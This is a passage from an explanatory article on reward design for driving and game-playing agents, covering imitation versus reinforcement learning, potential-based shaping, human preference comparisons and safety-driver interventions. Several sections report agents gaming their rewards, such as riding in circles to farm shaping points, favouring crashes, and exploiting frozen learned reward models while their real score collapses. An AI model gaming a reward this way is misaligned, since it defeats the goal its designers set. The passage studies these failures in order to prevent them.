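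The reinforcement-learning agent practised for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving. Its reward depended on five things: progress towards the goal, speed, collisions, driving on the pavement and driving in the opposite lane. The imitation agent learned from only about 14 hours of recorded driving. The table shows the share of trips each agent completed in the town where it trained.

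| Task | Average distance | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 200 m | 89% | 95% |
| One turn | 400 m | 34% | 89% |
| Any destination | 770 m | 14% | 86% |
| Any destination, with traffic | 770 m | 7% | 83% |

The longer distances explain only part of the decline. If the agent's risk of failure per metre had stayed the same as on the straight road, it would have completed about 79 per cent of the 400-metre trips and 64 per cent of the 770-metre ones. It had learned to drive straight but not to turn reliably. In a town it had never seen, with no traffic, it completed only 3 per cent of the trips to arbitrary destinations, while the imitation agent completed 40 per cent.

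The imitation agent saw the correct steering angle at every moment, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this advantage. The simulator was too slow for Dosovitskiy and colleagues to try many training settings, and they gave only the imitation agent altered copies of its images, which help a network cope with new scenes. They also note that 10 million steps is few for reinforcement learning, although the same method did well in a 3D maze with that much practice. The results are nine years old and are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do today.

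### Gran Turismo, where time is the goal

In a racing time trial, the only aim is to finish the lap as quickly as possible. There are no passengers, pedestrians or traffic lights to consider, so lap time measures success almost perfectly. Yet the researchers who trained agents for the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport* chose a different reward, which suggests that travel time has a problem beyond what it leaves out.

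Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe lap time as "a very sparse reward signal" whose changes are hard to trace to particular actions. They instead rewarded the agent at each step for progress, measured by how far the point on the track's centre line nearest the car had moved forward since the previous step. An agent that takes a bend badly then earns less reward within a second or so, rather than at the end of the lap.

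Fuchs and colleagues discounted future rewards, which made rewards easier to trace to actions but gave the car too little reason to brake before a bend. Early versions slid along the walls instead. Depending on its size, a fixed penalty for touching the wall either had no effect or made the car learn to stand still. They solved this with a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed.

Their agents trained for 56 to 73 hours on four PlayStations, each running 20 cars, before they beat the fastest human lap in the main test. In that time, the cars drove an average of 946,000 km per training run. Across three combinations of car and track, the finished agents were 0.04 to 0.62 seconds faster than the best of up to 52,000 human players.

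Wurman, Barrett and colleagues built on this work in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) with an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy. It was also rewarded for progress, and penalised for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. Training on 10 PlayStations with 20 cars each, it could get around the track within a few hours and was faster than 95 per cent of human players within a day or two. It needed at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time, for a total of more than 45,000 hours of driving. In time trials it beat three of the world's best players by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

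Wurman and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every step, which is effectively a penalty on travel time. Agents trained with that reward apparently took more than 130 seconds per lap, slower than most human players, while agents trained with the usual reward averaged 114.47 seconds. This is the most direct evidence here that agents learn slowly from travel time even when it is the right goal, although these agents might have caught up with more training.

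Random variation in lap times can't explain much of that gap. Lap times for the trained agent that Fuchs and colleagues tested varied by only 0.015 seconds, so a few laps would be enough to detect a gain of 0.05 seconds. The game has almost none of the randomness that hides small improvements on a real road, so exploration and credit assignment are the likelier causes.

Even the progress reward didn't solve every exploration problem. A driver can use the low air pressure behind another car to overtake only when close behind it on a long straight, which may never happen in a whole race. Wurman and colleagues therefore set up this situation throughout training. They worked with a retired competitive player to choose the moments that mattered most on each track.

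Other researchers also rewarded progress along the track when the goal was the minimum lap time. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes their *Gran Turismo* agents, which drive partly from camera images.

### Why people learn to drive in about 30 hours

A teenager can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while Sophy's cars drove far longer than that before they could get around one track. This may be because the human brain has better built-in rewards. Pain, fear and curiosity give people feedback long before they reach their destination. Curiosity rewards have also helped agents in Atari games where points are rare.

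The rival explanation is that the teenager is less of a beginner than an untrained agent. By 17, a person has spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, with a brain that evolution had already shaped for these tasks. People have also spent more than a century redesigning roads, signs and cars to suit human drivers. In the earlier example, a new driver who keeps the car on the road with probability 0.9999 each second completes 94 per cent of ten-minute trips. That driver could start learning from travel time on the first day, even though an untrained agent learns nothing from the same reward.

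Video games provide some evidence for this. In a 2018 study, people normally took less than two minutes to finish a simple platform game. When researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies so that players couldn't recognise them, it took more than 20 minutes. The goal was the same, but players could no longer use what they already knew. Work on the effective horizon also supports this. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from already trained policies on 82 of their tasks, and the effective horizon predicted how much this changed the amount of practice needed.

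Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, has compared the teenager's 30 hours with the 15 years and billions of dollars that companies have spent on self-driving cars. He made the comparison while calling for more research on reward design, but he has since said that he doesn't credit human rewards for the difference. He thinks people can do things that current AI can't because the brain learns in a better way, and that even a very capable AI could have a fairly simple reward.

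Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with a program's entire training, but he argues that experience can't be the whole explanation. As far as he knows, nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that the companies would have used one if it existed. One critic thinks that brain size may explain much of the remaining gap, since the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer. The critic gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent that plans ahead, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is still hundreds of times more practice than the teenager gets.

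Neither side of this dispute attributes the difference mainly to the reward. Human learning speed is also weak evidence about rewards, because people differ from driving agents in their experience, in their brains or networks, and in how they learn. The *Gran Turismo* test, by contrast, compared agents in the same game. Learner drivers also get help that no reward provides, such as an instructor who tells them to brake earlier or turn the wheel less.

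## Adding intermediate rewards for progress

In reward shaping, the designer adds an extra reward $F$ for apparent progress to the original reward $r$ that the agent gets after each action, and the agent trains on the sum $r + F$. This gives the agent earlier feedback on what worked, but it can also change which behaviour has the highest return.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the other half.

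Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for each move that doesn't reach the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each of these moves that goes toward it. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. An agent that repeats this long enough earns more than it would by going straight to the goal.

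The same thing can happen on the 10 km trip. Suppose the designer adds 1 point for every metre by which the car gets closer to its destination. A car that circles a roundabout at 30 km/h earns an average of 2.65 points a second, or 1.65 after the penalty for time. Driving straight to the destination in 600 seconds gives a return of 9,400, while circling for 20 minutes first and arriving just before the time limit gives about 11,400.

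*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses the bicycle to illustrate what happens when a designer rewards a means, such as getting closer, as if it were the end. (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has the bicycle circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled the starting point.)

Rewards for driving well can also discourage a car from arriving. Goto, Kizumi and Iwasaki (2025), in *Design of Reward Function on Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*, score each step from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as speed and distance from other cars, and multiply the scores together. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for 0.9 points per step or reach the goal for 1 point, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$. Goto and colleagues therefore divide the last reward by $1-0.99$ as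 well, which makes arriving worth 100. This works only if the last step scores well, because at 0.85 arriving would be worth 85, less than staying.

The robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses the same effect. Every episode has the same length, and the robot earns more per step for standing in the finish zone than for driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode has 1,000 steps, driving earns 2 points per step and standing at the finish earns 3. Arriving after 400 steps gives 2,600 points and arriving after 500 gives 2,500, so the faster run earns more without any penalty for time. Discounting weakens this incentive far from the finish, where the robot learns from an additional reward for moving forward.

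### The middle of the road and the racing line

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive in a rally video game, using only camera images and the car's speed. They considered the game's own score, which comes at the end of the track, much too sparse to learn from. An earlier reward used the car's speed $v$ and the angle $\alpha$ between its heading and the road. It let the car slide along the guard rail, because the rail runs in the same direction as the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the car's distance $d$ from the middle:

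$$r = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

In a test on one track, the car hit objects 2.3 times per kilometre instead of 9.2, and training converged faster. Its average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h.

The fastest way through a bend usually cuts across the inside, but the trained cars didn't take it. Jaritz and colleagues said this was because the network did not anticipate bends well enough and the car always steered to stay in the middle. A car pointing straight along the road at $d = 0.3$ would have to go 43 per cent faster to get the same reward as it would in the middle. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Goto and colleagues used a reward that combined its scores differently, and their simulated car did learn to take the inside of corners.

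Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues surveyed included this kind of shaping. Some rewarded overtaking, and one encouraged the car to steer straight at all times. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### A bonus that cannot change the ranking

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising situations. When an action takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

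$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, this is simply the change in potential. Moving to a better situation earns points, and moving back loses the same number.

The proof needs only addition. Let $s_0$ be the situation at the start and $s_t$ the situation after action $t$. Over an episode of $T$ actions, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t) - \gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_{t-1})\right]$$

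Written out, the terms are

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \left[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\right]$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, just as the intermediate scores cancel in an Atari game. This leaves

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

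If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the return with shaping is

$$G'_\gamma = G_\gamma - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including the order of the bad ones.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an agent can earn more for the wrong outcome if the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode. An agent can finish in one place for a reward of 0 or in another for a reward of 100, but the designer has mistakenly given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With a starting potential of zero and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gets 990 for finishing in the wrong place and about 110 for finishing in the right one. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original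 rewards of 0 and 100. The final potential must be zero however the episode ends, including when time runs out. A stretch of road can have a potential of −300 while the car is passing through, but its potential must be zero if the episode ends there.

The discount factor in the formula also matters. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. An agent that gains 10 points of potential now and gives them back ten actions later loses only 9.04 in discounted terms. Each loop then brings a net gain of 0.96, so going in circles can become worthwhile again.

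Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form has this guarantee. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that for any other kind of shaping reward, there is some task in which an agent can exploit it. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

### Shaping the 10 km trip

For the car, a natural potential is minus the estimated seconds to the destination. It starts at −600 and rises to 0 on arrival. This example has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

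In a second of good driving, the estimated time remaining falls from 600 seconds to 599. The extra reward is +1, which cancels the penalty of −1 for time, so the car gets 0. At half speed, the estimate falls by half a second and the car gets −0.5. If the car drives in a circle and returns to the same point, the extra rewards add up to zero, leaving the penalty for the time the circle took.

| Outcome | Original return | Extra rewards | Return with shaping |
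|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive in 600 seconds | −600 | +600 | 0 |
| Circle for 30 seconds, then arrive | −630 | +600 | −30 |
| Drive at half speed throughout | −1,200 | +600 | −600 |
| Stay parked | −1,800 | +600 | −1,200 |
| Crash after 60 seconds, ending the episode | −60 | +600 | +540 |

The parked car gets its extra 600 points all at once, when time runs out and its potential goes from −600 to 0. It still finishes 1,200 points behind a car that arrives on time, the same gap as without shaping, so the extra points don't favor staying parked.

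Without intermediate rewards, a 640-second trip gave the agent only one number for judging all 6,400 commands. Intermediate rewards spread the 40-point loss over the moments when the car fell behind. If the car lost 30 seconds at a red light and 10 by taking a bend badly, the rewards show the two losses separately.

Small steering errors still barely change the reward. A car pointing 2 degrees away from the direction of the road makes 99.94 per cent of the progress it would make pointing straight ahead, so the error reduces the reward for that command by only 0.00006 points. The designer could give the agent clearer feedback on steering by including the car's position in the potential, for example by subtracting 5 points for each metre the car is from the middle of the lane.

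A car that moves over by a metre to pass a cyclist would then lose 5 points and get them back when it returned. Under an ordinary penalty of 5 points per metre per second, it would lose 50 points if it stayed out for ten seconds. The potential encourages a beginner to return to the middle without imposing a net penalty on a good driver who leaves it and comes back. None of the rewards that Jaritz and colleagues compared treated lane position this way.

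Shaping does not remove the advantage of the crash in the last row of the table. The car gets 0 for each of the first 60 seconds, then +540 when the crash raises its potential from −540 to 0. Arriving gives a total of 0, so crashing still scores 540 points more, the same gap as without shaping. An agent that learns faster may only learn to crash sooner.

If the designer forgot to set the potential to zero after a crash, the car would not get those 540 points, and crashing would return 0, the same as arriving. The mistake would act as a crash penalty equal to the remaining travel time, so a crash ten seconds from the destination would be penalized by only 10 points. If the designer instead sets the potential to zero and includes a crash penalty of 10,000 in the original reward, the early crash has a shaped return of −9,460. The designer can then choose the size of the penalty based on how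 bad a crash is.

### How much faster the agent learns

The benefit depends partly on the learning algorithm. In the basic policy-gradient estimate, shaping raises both the return $G$ and the average return $b$ by 600, so the estimate doesn't change. To benefit, an algorithm has to use the individual rewards, as Q-learning does. Commands that make different amounts of progress then get different rewards on the first trip.

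A perfect potential would equal the best return the agent could still get from each situation. Klassen notes that the best achievable shaped return would then be zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. The agent could judge an action by its immediate result. But someone who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so designers use an estimate.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potential as its starting estimates. Shaping therefore gives the agent a rough first guess, which it can correct with experience. According to the Brown University slides, a bad potential can slow learning and make the agent waste time exploring the wrong places, even though the best policy stays the same.

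Most direct tests of shaping are small. Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid to the opposite corner, where each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and was otherwise replaced by a random one. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, and they also tried half that value. In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021), an agent on a 5 by 5 grid rarely found the reward of 1,000 without shaping, and adding shaping improved its performance significantly. Neither result shows how much shaping would speed up learning to steer a car.

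The racing experiments are closer to driving, but they did not isolate the effect of potential-based shaping. Jaritz and colleagues compared two rewards that both gave frequent feedback. In *Gran Turismo*, agents rewarded for progress drove much faster laps than agents penalized for time, but the two rewards also defined different goals. Every car that finishes a lap makes the same total progress along the track, so without discounting or a fixed driving time, a faster lap would earn no extra reward.

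Designers can also speed up learning without changing the reward. Jaritz and colleagues started each attempt at a random checkpoint instead of at the beginning, so the agents didn't have to master the early bends before practising later ones. The share of the track they explored rose by 32 per cent on a snowy track and 65 per cent on a mountain track.

### Rewards that designers tune by hand

The published driving rewards were designed by trial and error, which is common in other tasks too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

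Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Designers can add points for not being thirsty, because drinking is a step towards eating.

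The researchers trained agents on many such rewards and counted the steps each agent spent without hunger. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking of the rewards correlated little with the old one. One reward gave +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It worked well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99. A reward tuned with one algorithm may therefore make another algorithm look worse than it is.

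Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could. In 68 per cent of cases, the reward fitted the expert's own choice of algorithm or settings too closely. More seriously, 53 per cent of the experts wrote a reward for which the best policy did something significantly different from the task they had in mind, even though the game had only a few squares. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the agent maximises the sum of those ratings over time.

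Rewards that seem sensible for each state can still favor bad behavior overall. Suppose, for example, that an agent gets 1 point for each step it is fed, 0.9 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for each step it is both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays by the water is thirsty for about one step in 11 and averages 0.73 points per step. An agent that eats until it gets thirsty might spend 10 steps fed, 4 steps reaching the water and drinking, and 3 steps walking back, which averages 0.51 points per step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay by the water and never eat.

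Knox and colleagues object to trial and error when the designer changes the goal because a different one is easier for the agent to learn. They accept changes to the goal if watching the agent has taught the designer something about what people want. They also accept adjusting the shaping reward if the designer has defined the goal separately, because this is just another way of improving how the agent learns.

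### Driving rewards written by language models

A language model can take over much of this trial and error. In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a description of a highway-driving task and the simulator's code without its reward function. The model wrote several candidate rewards as short programs. The researchers trained a driving agent on each one, then gave the model the best candidate and its results, such as the collision rate, and asked for improved versions. They switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Haiku, which was smaller and cheaper and gave better results.

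The early generated rewards did worse than the simulator's own, which experts had written, but after five rounds they did better. Han and colleagues tested them in three traffic settings with 100 scenarios each, and the average success rate was 22 per cent higher than with the experts' reward. They kept the simulator's training settings, which its developers had tuned for the experts' reward, so the settings did not favour the language model. But only the language model could revise its reward using the results.

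People still decided what counted as success, which was making 40 decisions without a collision. A car could succeed even if it drove uncomfortably or unnecessarily slowly, or forced others to brake. Emunds and colleagues' 2026 Atari rewards also relied on people to say what mattered, because the language model that wrote them had the game's manual.

One of the model's revisions shows why the measure matters. The reward had been the lowest of three scores, for avoiding collisions, keeping a suitable speed and staying in the right-hand lane. The model replaced it with a weighted sum in which avoiding collisions counted for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each. A crash had previously reduced the whole reward to almost nothing, but now a car could get 0.4 points at the moment it crashed if it was in the right-hand lane at a suitable speed.

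That doesn't by itself make crashing worthwhile, because a car that keeps driving can collect more points afterwards. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the simulator's designers forbid negative rewards because an agent facing a negative return might prefer to end the episode early by causing a collision. Without negative rewards, it gains nothing by stopping early. On a trip with a destination, the same rule could encourage the car to delay arriving for as long as it can, but this problem doesn't arise in the highway test, which has no destination.

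## Getting the missing part of the goal from people

Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, so it can't add anything that the original reward left out, but people can. Most drivers couldn't write a formula for good driving, but they can demonstrate it, pick the better of two drives and tell when someone needs to take over from the car. Researchers have used all three kinds of input as training data.

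### Copying a driver

The most direct method is imitation, which was used in the early CARLA test and needs no reward. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that the driver's recorded actions define the desired behaviour, and a network learns to predict them from what the driver could see.

The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If $o_t$ is the observation at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is the driver's action, training reduces

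$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

A recording of the 10 km trip contains about 6,000 such pairs, each with a correct answer for the network. If the driver slows down near schools and leaves cyclists two metres of room, the network can pick up both habits without anyone writing a rule for either.

Copying fails when the car gets into situations that the recordings don't cover. Good drivers rarely let the car drift halfway out of its lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small steering error can put the car in that position, where the network's next action is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. More recordings help, but as *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) points out, nobody can record an expert's response to every situation.

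The demonstrator's skill also limits what an agent can learn by copying. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used recordings of an expert game tester who lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. An agent that copied those games perfectly would lose by the same average.

### Inferring a reward from driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to look for the reward that would make the driver's behaviour a good choice. An agent can then train with this reward, even in situations the driver never met.

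*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who always stops at red lights may want to obey the law or only to avoid a collision. Both aims lead to the same driving at busy junctions, so we can't tell from recordings made there which aim the driver has. But an agent trained only to avoid collisions would drive through a red light at an empty junction.

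Some of the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited recordings. A reward of 0 for everything makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Recordings of the best policy also cannot show whether the reward includes potential-based shaping.

A common way to narrow the choice is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose the drive with the higher return. In the *maximum-entropy* version, the probability of a drive $\tau$ is

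$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the drive's return under the inferred reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two ways to pass a cyclist, and a driver leaves plenty of room on 95 occasions out of 100. Leaving room is then 19 times as probable as passing close, so its return must be higher by $\ln 19$, or about 2.9 points.

The formula turns the driver's habits into a number, but it doesn't show what the 2.9 points are for. The driver may care about the cyclist or may just like driving near the centre line. These two explanations call for different driving on an empty road.

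In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) tried inverse reinforcement learning in a driving simulator. The inferred reward depended on the car's distance sensors roughly as expected, and after a few rounds of learning the agent avoided collisions and changed lanes much as people do.

### Choosing the better of two clips

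People can often judge a performance they couldn't give themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such judgments to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks without showing the agents the score.

Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it on rewards predicted by a second network.
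2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to judge.
3. The second network, which predicts the reward, learns to agree with the person's choices.

Let $\hat r$ be the predicted reward for one moment in a clip. The network's prediction of the chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B is

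$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_A \hat r}}{e^{\sum_A \hat r} + e^{\sum_B \hat r}}$$

where each sum runs over the moments in one clip. Elo ratings work in a similar way, with clips in place of chess players. Training reduces $-\ln P$ for the choice that the person actually made.

As an invented example, clip A shows a car passing a cyclist quickly and closely, and clip B shows it slowing down and leaving two metres. The network has so far learned to value speed, so its rewards add up to 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Its predicted chance that the person will prefer A is

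$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{4.48}{4.48 + 1.65} \approx 0.73$$

The person picks B, which had a predicted chance of only 0.27, so the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31. Training therefore lowers the rewards for what happens in A and raises them for what happens in B. If training swaps the totals, to 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the loss falls to 0.31. The network can then score thousands of similar moments in the same way, including ones that nobody has watched.

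People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. They also trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, and each experiment with human feedback took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. A longer version of the paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), puts the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment.

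The simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

### Teaching a car to keep pace with traffic

Enduro is an Atari racing game in which the player tries to overtake other cars. The learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used did badly when trained on the game's score, because an agent that acts at random rarely passes a car. Agents trained on people's choices did better. The people tended to favour any progress towards passing, which gave the agents useful feedback before they had overtaken a car.

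The researchers then used comparisons to teach the agent a different goal. In what they called "even mode", the better clip was the one where the car stayed level with the others. After about 1,300 comparisons, which would take one to two hours at the usual speed, the agent drove almost exactly level with other cars for much of the game, but it still had trouble when the background changed.

The score would have been a misspecified reward for this task because it favours overtaking. A programmer with access to the positions of all the cars could probably have written a suitable reward, but the people only had to watch and choose.

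### The score against comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on both comparisons and demonstrations, then compared them with agents trained on the real score and the same demonstrations.

| Game | Trained on comparisons | Trained on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
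| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the game score did better than agents trained on comparisons in seven of the nine games. A program made the comparisons by looking up which clip had earned more points, so human error can't explain the gap. However, the agents trained on the score saw a reward at every step, while the others had only 6,800 comparisons plus some that the program generated from the demonstrations.

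Part of the problem is that a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, and the comparison gives the same result. The agent may then learn to go after small, frequent gains, as it may with clipped rewards. In Seaquest, the comparisons didn't show how much more the player earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to surface.

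Real people did about as well as the program in most games and clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by missing the ball and hitting it easily on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became too cautious to explore. These people were trying to help, but they were in effect designing a shaping reward, with the usual risks.

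Comparisons also can't help an agent that never does anything worth preferring. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations showed them where to go and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Agents can also hack the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

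Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting reward hacking when people kept comparing clips throughout training, because the bad behaviour soon appeared in the clips and people judged it worse. This works only if people can see the fault. In a clip of one or two seconds, they can see a car pass too close to a cyclist, but not that it has taken a needlessly long route.

### Driving until someone takes over

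Kendall and colleagues trained a real car with a reward based on how far it drove before its safety driver took control. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera, drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent observed the camera image, speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed.

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver intervened, so the undiscounted return was in effect the distance driven. The episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the agent couldn't earn more by speeding. After each episode, the driver put the car back in the middle of the lane while the network trained on what had happened.

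| Policy | Practice | Distance driven in practice | Interventions in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 299 m | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 196 m | 0 |

The better agent used an extra network that learned to compress each image into a short description. After 15 minutes of practice, the agent drove the whole road without help.

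The reward formula contained only speed, and the agent had no map. The safety driver supplied the goal of staying in the lane by taking over when the car left it and could not recover. If the driver had also taken over whenever the car came too close to a cyclist, the same formula would have penalised close passing.

The interventions also made the reward easier to learn from, because a steering mistake cut off the reward within seconds. The better agent's practice episodes averaged about 18 metres, which takes at least 6 seconds at 10 km/h.

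The safety driver sometimes intervened because another driver wanted to use the road, not because the agent had driven badly. Kendall and colleagues therefore gave the safety driver an "undo" command, which deleted the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Deciding when to use it also required human judgement, since the reward formula couldn't distinguish between these two kinds of intervention.

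The result is impressive for 15 minutes of practice, but the task was narrow. Kendall and colleagues tested the agent on the road where it had trained, and their published figures are for the best run of each type. They had also used a simulator to choose the training settings, and the 15 minutes don't include that time.

They point out that the reward ignores the destination and that an agent might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. The feedback also becomes rarer as the car improves. If a car needs help once every 2,000 km, its safety driver will intervene about once every 40 hours at 50 km/h. At that stage, the reward is almost as uninformative about individual commands as travel time, and the safety driver has to stay alert for something that hardly ever happens.

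### A little human driving beside a simple reward

A designer can write down the easy part of the goal and take the rest from recordings of people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated drivers with +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Copies of the same agent controlled every road user during training, and they could learn to drive safely with one another without any human data.

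But agents that practise only with copies of themselves may settle on customs that people don't share. The reward doesn't penalize driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, and if all the copies do the same, they don't crash.

Cornelisse and colleagues first used behavioural cloning to train a network on a small amount of human driving, and then stopped updating it. They call this network the *anchor*. A new agent then trained on the simple reward, with a penalty whenever its choices differed from the anchor's. For an observation $o$, the penalty is proportional to

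$$D = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

where $\tau$ gives the anchor's probability for each action and $\pi$ gives the agent's. Suppose the only choices are to brake or to drive on, and the anchor brakes with probability 0.8. If the agent brakes with probability 0.1, $D$ is 1.36. If it brakes with probability 0.6, $D$ is only 0.09. The agent can still depart from human habits when the gain in reward is large enough, so it doesn't have to copy the anchor's mistakes.

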